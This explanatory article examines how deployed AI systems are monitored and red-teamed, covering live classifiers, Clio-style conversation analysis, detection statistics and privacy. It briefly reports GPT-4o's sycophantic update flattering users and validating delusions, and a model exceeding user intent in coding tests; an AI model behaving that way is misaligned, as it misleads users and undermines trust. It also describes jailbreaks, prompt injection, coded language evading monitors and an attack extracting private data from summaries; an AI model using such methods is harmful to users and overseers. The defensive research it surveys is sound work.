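# Monitoring and Adversarial Testing as Evidence for the Safety of Deployed AI Systems

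## What monitoring and adversarial testing each examine

Monitoring and adversarial testing are two ways to find out how safe a deployed AI system is. Monitoring means examining what users send to the system and what it returns. Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means searching for inputs that make the system fail, for instance by explaining how to commit a crime when it should refuse. AI companies do both, and government institutes and private security firms do much of the testing.

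Monitoring and adversarial testing examine deployed AI systems, which include more than a language model. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and generates more text. To offer it to the public, a company adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, filters, and rules about who gets access to what. A deployed system is the model and these additions in real use. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the system from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse, filtering, or banning an account.

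### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks an assistant why her yeast cultures keep dying and tells it to look up a better protocol online. An input filter scores her message, which then reaches the model along with the company's standing instructions, which she normally doesn't see. While working on an answer, the model calls a search tool, which adds the text of a web page to the model's input alongside her question. An output filter scores the answer as the model writes it. The student reads the answer, and the system logs the exchange.

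OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, describes a real example of this path. A fast classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into categories) checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity, as the yeast question probably does. A slower model then matches the answer to a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For two of the three models in the family, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the numbers that the model computes internally while it writes. If these classifiers flag the text as likely to be harmful, the system holds it back until a separate check confirms or rules out the harm. The student would presumably get her answer, perhaps after a short pause.

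A live classifier is any model that scores requests or answers as they happen and can trigger a block. An input classifier scores the request, an output classifier scores the answer, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the request that prompted it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that coded language can get past a classifier that has only the answer, but is easier to recognise alongside the request. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), instead of blocking, the company can add instructions mid-conversation that steer the model away from a harmful reply.

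Retrospective review starts after a conversation ends. Anthropic groups stored conversations by topic. For some risks, it also summarizes each interaction and then looks across the summaries from one account to catch misuse that looks harmless one message at a time, such as an automated propaganda campaign. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, who can restrict or ban them.

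Monitoring is used both to prevent harm and to gather evidence about it. OpenAI lists measuring how common a harm is, alongside detecting abuse and enforcing policy, among the uses of the infrastructure its text and voice models share. A classifier can prevent harm by blocking an answer, and the number of blocked answers is evidence of what users attempt, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers got past the classifier.

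The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the word more broadly. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report mostly about the obstacles to monitoring, define it as any type of measurement of a system after that system has entered at least partial working operation. They sort it into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended;
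- operations: whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure;
- human factors: whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality;
- security: whether it withstands attacks and misuse;
- compliance: whether it follows laws and directives;
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing.

Inputs and outputs are examined mainly in functionality and security monitoring. Read literally, the NIST definition of monitoring would also include a red team attacking a live system.

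A tester can attack this path at several points, including the user's message, the web page that the search tool fetches, and the filters. Some tests skip most of the path. OpenAI runs its standard jailbreak evaluations on the model alone, without the full set of production safeguards, so those scores describe one layer of the system, and an attack that succeeds against the model may still fail against the whole system. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a survey of the field chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term defence-in-depth for combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

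### Misuse, third-party attacks and plain failure

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's main user tries to get around restrictions on its output. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, reported in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

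The attacker can also be someone the user has never met. Language models take in instructions and data through the same channel, so a person who controls a web page can plant instructions in it for an assistant to read. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. The victim is often the user. If our student asked an innocent question and the assistant read a tampered page to answer it, her private files could leak.

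A system can also fail without an attacker. It can invent a fact or delete a file that nobody asked it to touch. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor did, though the absolute rates were still low. In a September 2026 post about a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that a model with advanced hacking skills could do harm "even in the absence of a malicious user" if it were misaligned, meaning that it acted on aims its developers did not intend. The literature on attacks mostly leaves out such failures. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their scope, whereas, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report treats malfunction as a separate category alongside misuse and systemic risks.

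The cause of a failure affects where evidence of it appears. When someone misuses a system, their request is in the log, though it may be disguised. A monitor that checks only user messages will miss an injected instruction, because the instruction isn't in them. When the system makes an ordinary mistake, the exchange can look normal to everyone, including the user who believed it.

Testing against attackers requires a threat model, which states who might cause harm and with what skill, access and budget. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can only send queries, those who can alter documents the system will read, and those who can change the model itself. They also classify attackers by how much they know about the model, from everything to almost nothing. For failures with no attacker, a description of ordinary use takes the place of the threat model.

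### The average request and the worst one

The two kinds of evidence bear on different quantities. Fix one unwanted behaviour. Let p(x) be the elicitation probability of an input x, the chance that the system shows the behaviour when it answers x once. Let D(x) be the share of real traffic that consists of x, and let A be the set of inputs that an attacker within the threat model could produce. Then:

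**Average failure rate** = the sum of D(x) · p(x) over all inputs x

**Worst-case failure rate** = the largest p(x) among the inputs x in A

Monitoring estimates the average rate of failure, while adversarial testing searches for the worst case. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) drew a version of this distinction for machine learning in general in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and tested it on image classifiers. They pointed out that a model with low expected risk can still perform arbitrarily badly on any single input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) is motivated by the same concern about language models, which can behave well on average and still produce very bad outputs on very rare inputs.

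In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy's chatbot answers a million questions a day, and in ten of its answers it gives out instructions it should have refused, an average failure rate of 1 in 100,000. A jailbreak that no customer has yet found works 19 times out of 20. A monitor that caught every failure would correctly report a failure rate of 0.001%, and a red team that found the jailbreak would correctly report that it works 95% of the time.

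One customer then discovers the jailbreak and uses it twenty times in a day. That adds about 19 failures and raises the average to roughly 29 in a million, which a busy analyst could easily mistake for noise. Then the method appears on a forum, and 5,000 jailbreak requests arrive in a day on top of the usual million. About 4,750 succeed, and the average failure rate rises to nearly half a percent, more than four hundred times its original level. The chatbot has not changed during this time, so an average taken from last month's traffic depends on what last month's users did as well as on the system.

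A good result in adversarial testing doesn't establish that a system's average risk is low, because testers can only report the worst input they found. As Uesato and colleagues stressed, that gives a lower bound on the true worst-case risk. One image-recognition defence in their study had kept 75% accuracy under the attack used in its original evaluation, but fell to 0% under a stronger one. If testers could establish that the worst-case risk was tiny, and the attacker's inputs included the ordinary ones, the average risk would have to be tiny too, since an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it.

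A second chatbot might fail on one question in 500, however the user words it. A red team that made 200 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures. Answering a million questions a day, the same chatbot would fail about 2,000 times daily.

p(x) involves chance because language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer today and a harmful one tomorrow. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the randomness switched on, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Small probabilities matter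 at scale. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

Both kinds of result exist for GPT-5.6. To estimate typical behaviour before release, OpenAI took past conversations from users who allow such use of their data, had the flagship version of the new model rewrite the final reply, and graded the replies automatically. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. The UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards against cyber misuse and found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. The two results should not be compared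 directly, because harassment and hacking are different behaviours. The institute's testers also had the exact policy wording, live feedback from the classifiers and other help that an outside attacker would lack, so their A, in the notation above, was larger than such an attacker's.

Some published scores measure neither a model's average error rate in deployment nor its worst case. OpenAI builds one regular benchmark from difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, and it warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". They aren't worst cases either, because nobody adapts the questions to the model's replies. Another test of the same model comes closer to measuring the worst case. An automated attacker changes tactics as it talks with the model, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it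 gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, so the score explicitly depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

### Scoring a detector

A monitor can make mistakes. Each exchange is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful exchange | Harmless exchange |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor flags it** | Correct detection | False alarm |
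| **Monitor does not flag it** | Miss | Correct pass |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful. But the base rate strongly affects how many of the flagged exchanges a reviewer will find to be harmful. When harm is very rare, most of them can be false alarms even if the monitor is good.

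For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports overall recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. It measured these on a set of deliberately challenging examples, some real and some synthetic, whose labels experts and staff had checked. Real traffic has no labels, so to estimate how many cases the monitor missed, someone has to review a sample of what it let pass as well as what it flagged.

In adversarial testing, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that a human or automated grader counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. Like monitors, graders sometimes miss that behaviour or flag it when it is absent. Even a correct verdict may be only weak evidence of danger. The AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have used it.

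## What records of real use reveal and leave out

People send AI assistants millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read, and many are private. So the companies that hold these records mostly use language models to read them and report the patterns. The best-documented tool for this is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explained how Clio works and ran it on a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.

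### Sorting a million conversations

Clio works in six steps:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Each answer is a "facet". Software computes some facets directly, such as the number of turns.
2. An embedding model converts one of the written answers into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into clusters.
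3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges what is left from broad topics to narrow ones, and analysts browse the result as a map.

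The student's conversation about her dying yeast would probably end up in a cluster about troubleshooting lab work. An analyst would see the size of the cluster but not what she wrote.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones, so Clio may be less accurate on real chats. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

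Building web and mobile apps was the largest use, at over 10% of conversations. But Clio also found thousands of narrower clusters, including dream interpretation and the use of Claude as game master for Dungeons & Dragons. Testers can only test for problems that somebody has thought of, and few people writing safety tests in 2024 were considering dream interpretation.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to one coordinated operation, and Anthropic banned them.

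Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and they compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where the two disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumés and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison uses the model's ratings as the standard, however, so it would miss any kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers overlooked.

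Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

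The researchers never saw the conversations themselves, which made errors hard to catch. The percentages from a tool like this also depend partly on how the questions are worded. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters.

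### Counting users in trouble

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio's approach to look for harm to users who had no malicious intent. They took 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model then rated how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions.

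About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. That would be 76,000 a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the traffic.

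These numbers are rougher than they look. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, that measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". Since severe cases are so rare, rating a few moderate ones too high could inflate the severe total a lot. The ratings also measure only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true figure is probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to mention it.

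OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. The table gives these estimates, and its last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around then.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
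| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, and the message figure for suicide also includes vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI called these its best current estimates and warned that they might change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on estimates of something this rare. OpenAI also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, so the totals need correcting for the detector's errors before they can be read as counts of people.

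OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% from Sharma and colleagues are hardly comparable. OpenAI's figure is a share of users in a week and describes the state those users seem to be in, while the other is a share of conversations and describes how Claude might affect someone's beliefs.

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates still appear to be the latest, though the newsletter Platformer hoped at the time that the company would publish updated figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week by September 2026. At the 2025 rate, 1.5 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning, but the models and the users have both changed since then, and outsiders can't tell whether the rate has changed too.

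The numbers are far larger when people are asked about support in general. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or similar help. Almost half of those in severe distress had done so. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which count signs of specific problems in a given week. It suggests that most people who bring their troubles to a chatbot never appear in the crisis statistics.

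Records kept over several years can also reveal change. Writing fell from 34% of ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, and practical advice is now the largest category at 28.1%. A test set built to match the traffic of 2024 would now contain too many writing requests. Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations on which users had sent feedback, moderate or severe potential for the problems they studied became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, but the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed.

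### An update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks didn't stop this. The update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the test results and the user trial were positive.

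OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. By then the public had also noticed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports of the model supporting outright delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

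GPT-4o's sycophancy wasn't rare, and a simple test might well have found it; OpenAI added such tests afterwards. The case therefore doesn't establish that real use catches what tests miss. The trial on a small group of users was also evidence from real use, and it was misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers. Sharma and colleagues later found the same problem in Claude's data, where users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that the researchers had flagged as potentially harmful. OpenAI thinks that training on thumbs-up ratings probably helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

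### What investigators find when they look for attackers

Developers also publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe misuse that their investigators found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers December 2025 to August 2026. The cases range from fake dating apps to state surveillance of dissidents. They also include efforts by Chinese AI firms to extract and copy Claude's abilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

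The most detailed case is a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. AI agents did much of the work, including checking whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and altering any that was detected until it no longer was. Humans mostly chose the targets and adjusted the workflow. A red team could have shown that a model was capable of each of these tasks, but not that a spy service had already combined them into a routine.

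These reports don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic picked the cases for being notable and new, and it states that they "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic also analysed a larger set of 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in its summary, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malicious software. That figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so if malicious code is easier to spot than, say, research on a victim, the true share among attackers is lower.

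### Use that the records miss

The published Clio studies and the 2026 pilot both leave out business customers. Even in safety investigations, Anthropic excludes some trusted organisations with zero-data-retention agreements. Work such as reading contracts or going through customers' records is probably concentrated in companies, so a failure specific to such work could be common and still be absent from every published figure.

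Usage records are even less complete for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone with suitable hardware to run. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out that somebody still holds usage data when people run such a model on a cloud company's servers, but nobody can collect that data at scale when people use their own machines. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a review for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found little evidence that anyone tracks and shares how people use open models. A user banned from a company's service can presumably switch to an open model, which would improve the company's misuse figures without making the world safer.

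Someone can also divide a harmful task among several accounts or providers, so that each company sees only a harmless-looking piece, or use someone else's credentials. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The records for that key would have mixed the company's own work with the criminals'. OpenAI notes that signals of risk may also be spread across messages within one account or buried in ordinary conversation.

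Conversation logs also don't normally record what happens after a chat ends, including a user's death. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died. The conversations contained the warning, but the people close to her didn't have them. Some of this evidence now comes out through the courts. OpenAI reports that a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT have been combined into a single proceeding in California.

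A flag is also useful only if someone acts on it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages they were meant to examine.

Practitioners complain about many of the same gaps. For the NIST report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants said they lacked trusted standards and often didn't know what to measure. Companies couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, or which AI tools their own employees were using on personal devices. Incident reports tended to follow news coverage.

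The workshops collected opinions, so they don't show how widespread these problems are. A system's effects on its users took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which fits the GPT-4o story. Rao and colleagues read this difference as a possible sign that the subject is underexplored.

### When the monitor flags nothing

Anthropic reports no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, during the period its September report covers. It says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may well be the reason. But it would also have reported none if attackers had used the models in ways its monitors couldn't recognise.

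A month without flags lowers the probability of misuse but does not rule it out, because the monitor may be unable to detect some kinds. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a new kind of misuse is going on, with ten cases in the past month, and a 50% chance that there is none. The monitor normally catches 80% of cases, but the analyst allows a 20% chance that it cannot detect this kind at all, perhaps because the users write in coded language. If the month ends without a flag, the analyst should lower the estimated chance of misuse from 50% to about 17%. Nearly all of that remaining chance comes from the possibility that the monitor cannot detect this kind of misuse, since otherwise it would almost certainly have flagged at least one of the ten cases.

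A working monitor would miss all ten cases only about once in ten million months. If the misuse is real, then, the monitor is almost certainly blind to it. Ignoring false alarms, the chance that the misuse is happening is now:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

That is lower than 50%, so the lack of alerts was some evidence. But the answer would still be 17% if the analyst had been worried about ten thousand cases instead of ten, because a monitor that can't detect the new misuse would miss all of them. More traffic therefore can't lower the number any further. Only evidence about the monitor can, such as a human review of conversations it let through, or a trial in which staff plant examples of the new misuse and check whether the monitor flags them.

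Tamkin and colleagues write that their tool, Clio, can't prove that a behaviour is absent, and that because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

### Who else should see the data

AI companies currently decide what usage data to publish. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should start asking for this data, beginning with statistics on how much people use a system, in which industries and regions, for what tasks, and how often applications give a model tools such as a web browser. Regulators could then compare these numbers with reports of accidents. For example, if reported errors in hospitals doubled in a year, regulators would need to know whether hospitals' use of AI had doubled too.

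There are precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration tracks the effects of medicines after they go on sale, and Britain's statistics office receives aggregated data from payment companies. The EU's AI Act already requires some such reporting. Pratt and Tanjaya likewise want companies to publish aggregated usage figures, and they suggest tools that would let users consent to sharing their chats with researchers.

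The obvious objection is privacy. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, support more monitoring but warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, especially as politics grows more authoritarian. Counts by industry would avoid most of this danger, since no official would need to read a chat. Stein and Dunlop also mention monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would protect private users but exclude the people in OpenAI's mental-health estimates.

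Another reply is that tools like Clio let outsiders study conversations without reading them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether this protects privacy, using their own copy of Clio. Their attack plants conversations designed to be grouped with a target's and to make the group's summary reveal private details. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats, and when they thought they had succeeded, they were almost always right.

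Anthropic had commissioned its own audit of the pilot data, in which privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed. Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because most of them would never be sampled and an attacker wouldn't know when a study was collecting data or what the researchers were asking. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have both pieces of information.

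On the numbers alone, Anthropic has the stronger argument for now. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, an attacker who needs 50 planted chats in the sample has to send about 50,000, and the target's own chat still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. But this protection comes from the sampling, and the layers of redaction add less than they seemed to. A regulator that analysed all traffic would lose the protection of sampling. Annamalai and colleagues prefer formal guarantees, which put a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about any one person, but Tamkin and colleagues had found such guarantees difficult to apply to written summaries.

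Any method that hides individuals also tends to hide rare events, so Anthropic turns off some of Clio's protections when it investigates misuse itself. Outsiders who receive only the protected summaries can check whether a broad pattern is common, but not whether the company missed one catastrophic conversation. That would require access closer to what Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Their job, however, is to verify safety practices and report incidents, and Amodei did not propose that they read users' chats.

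## How accurately live classifiers detect harmful use

A review of stored conversations can take days, and by then any harmful answer has reached the user. A live classifier can block the answer before the user sees it, but it runs on every message, so it has to be fast and use little compute. Because nearly every message is harmless, even a small rate of false alarms affects many innocent users.

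### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Developers start by writing down what the classifier should block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy, called a constitution, lists in ordinary language the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. The chemical-weapons version, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of allowed content, the classifier would block far too much harmless content.

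The team then generated most of its training examples using a language model with no refusal training, which wrote both harmful and harmless requests and answers to them. Software translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised some of them with known jailbreak techniques, and another model generated new attacks. The team added ordinary harmless requests, which it got from contractors rather than from users' chats, and trained a language model to tell harmful examples from harmless ones. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the policy and generate new examples.

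The output classifier produces a score predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, and updates it after every token (a word or part of a word). If the score passes a set threshold, the answer stops, possibly mid-sentence.

A company can respond to a flagged request without blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, most flagged requests to its Fable models go to a less capable model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including search results and files, so the student with the dying yeast could be switched to a different model because of a web page she never saw. A company can also let the answer through and send the exchange to a human reviewer, which is too slow to prevent harm but avoids interrupting anyone by mistake.

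The text of some requests doesn't show whether the use is harmful. Anthropic notes in its cybersecurity policy that security testers break into networks as part of their daily work, and that the difference between a tester and a criminal is who is asking and whether they have permission. If a developer decides to block all such requests, blocking a security tester counts as a correct detection, so a low false-positive rate doesn't mean that few legitimate users get blocked.

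### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on a public collection of real multi-turn chats by at most half a percentage point.

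Suppose a service has 10 million conversations, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. The table shows how one hypothetical classifier might sort them at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
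| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | about 1,000 | 6.5% |

The classifier in the middle row catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless ones. But there are almost 10 million harmless conversations, so it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000.

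Whether this is accurate enough depends on what happens after a flag. If the system only withholds an answer, it inconveniences 10,000 people and stops 95 dangerous answers, which seems acceptable if the danger is a biological weapon. Banning every flagged user would expel more than a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. If staff spent three minutes reviewing each flag, they would need about 500 hours.

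Moving from the middle threshold to the low one would catch four more harmful conversations and block 90,000 more harmless ones, or 22,500 for each extra harmful one caught. Deciding whether that is worth it requires some estimate of how bad a missed case would be.

A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error at once. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a deliberately wide safety margin that blocked almost all biology questions. It later cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% by rewriting the policy and retraining (Anthropic, 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A company can also hold back a model until its safeguards are ready. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

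### Why a cheap classifier often comes first

The most accurate classifiers are fairly large language models, and running one on every message takes a lot of compute. Many developers therefore use a cascade, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, in which a classifier that needs less compute checks every message and a more accurate one checks only the messages the first one flags. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only leads to a second check.

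In one cascade that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes, the first classifier costs about a third as much to run as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs:

1/3 + (0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.43

That is less than half as much. The next reduction has to come from the lightweight classifier, which now accounts for about 77% of the total.

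The second classifier's task is also easier because a larger share of the conversations it receives are harmful. If the first classifier sends it 5.5% of the 10 million conversations, including nearly all of the 100 harmful ones, then about 1 in 5,500 of those is harmful, compared with 1 in 100,000 at the start. But the harmless conversations it receives are the most suspicious-looking ones, so it will probably make more mistakes on them than it would on ordinary traffic.

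The drawback is that the second classifier cannot catch harmful exchanges that the first one misses. If the first catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 97% of those, the pair catches about 95%. Anthropic therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its known attacks.

### Estimating how common the harm is

The share of conversations that a classifier flags is a poor estimate of the share that are harmful. In the example above, the classifier flags about 0.101% of conversations, which is a hundred times the true rate of harm. If the classifier's error rates are known, there is a standard correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that the classifier correctly leaves alone, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. Flags come from two places:

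flagged share = (prevalence × recall) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives:

**True prevalence** = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

With the numbers from the example, this is:

(0.00100949 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00001

The calculation gives the correct answer, 1 in 100,000, only because the example supplies the exact false-positive rate of 0.1%. A small error in that rate would make the estimate badly wrong. Using 0.099% doubles the estimated rate of harm to about 2 in 100,000, and using 0.101% produces a number slightly below zero. To measure the false-positive rate that precisely, the company would need something like 10 million conversations that it already knew to be harmless.

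The correction is much more useful for common behaviour. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 3% of conversations as requests for medical advice. The corrected figure is about 2.2%. If the false-positive rate were really 1.1%, the corrected figure would fall only to 2.1%.

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a rate low enough for small detection errors to matter. If 0.07% were the raw share of users flagged by a detector that caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true rate would be about 0.02%.

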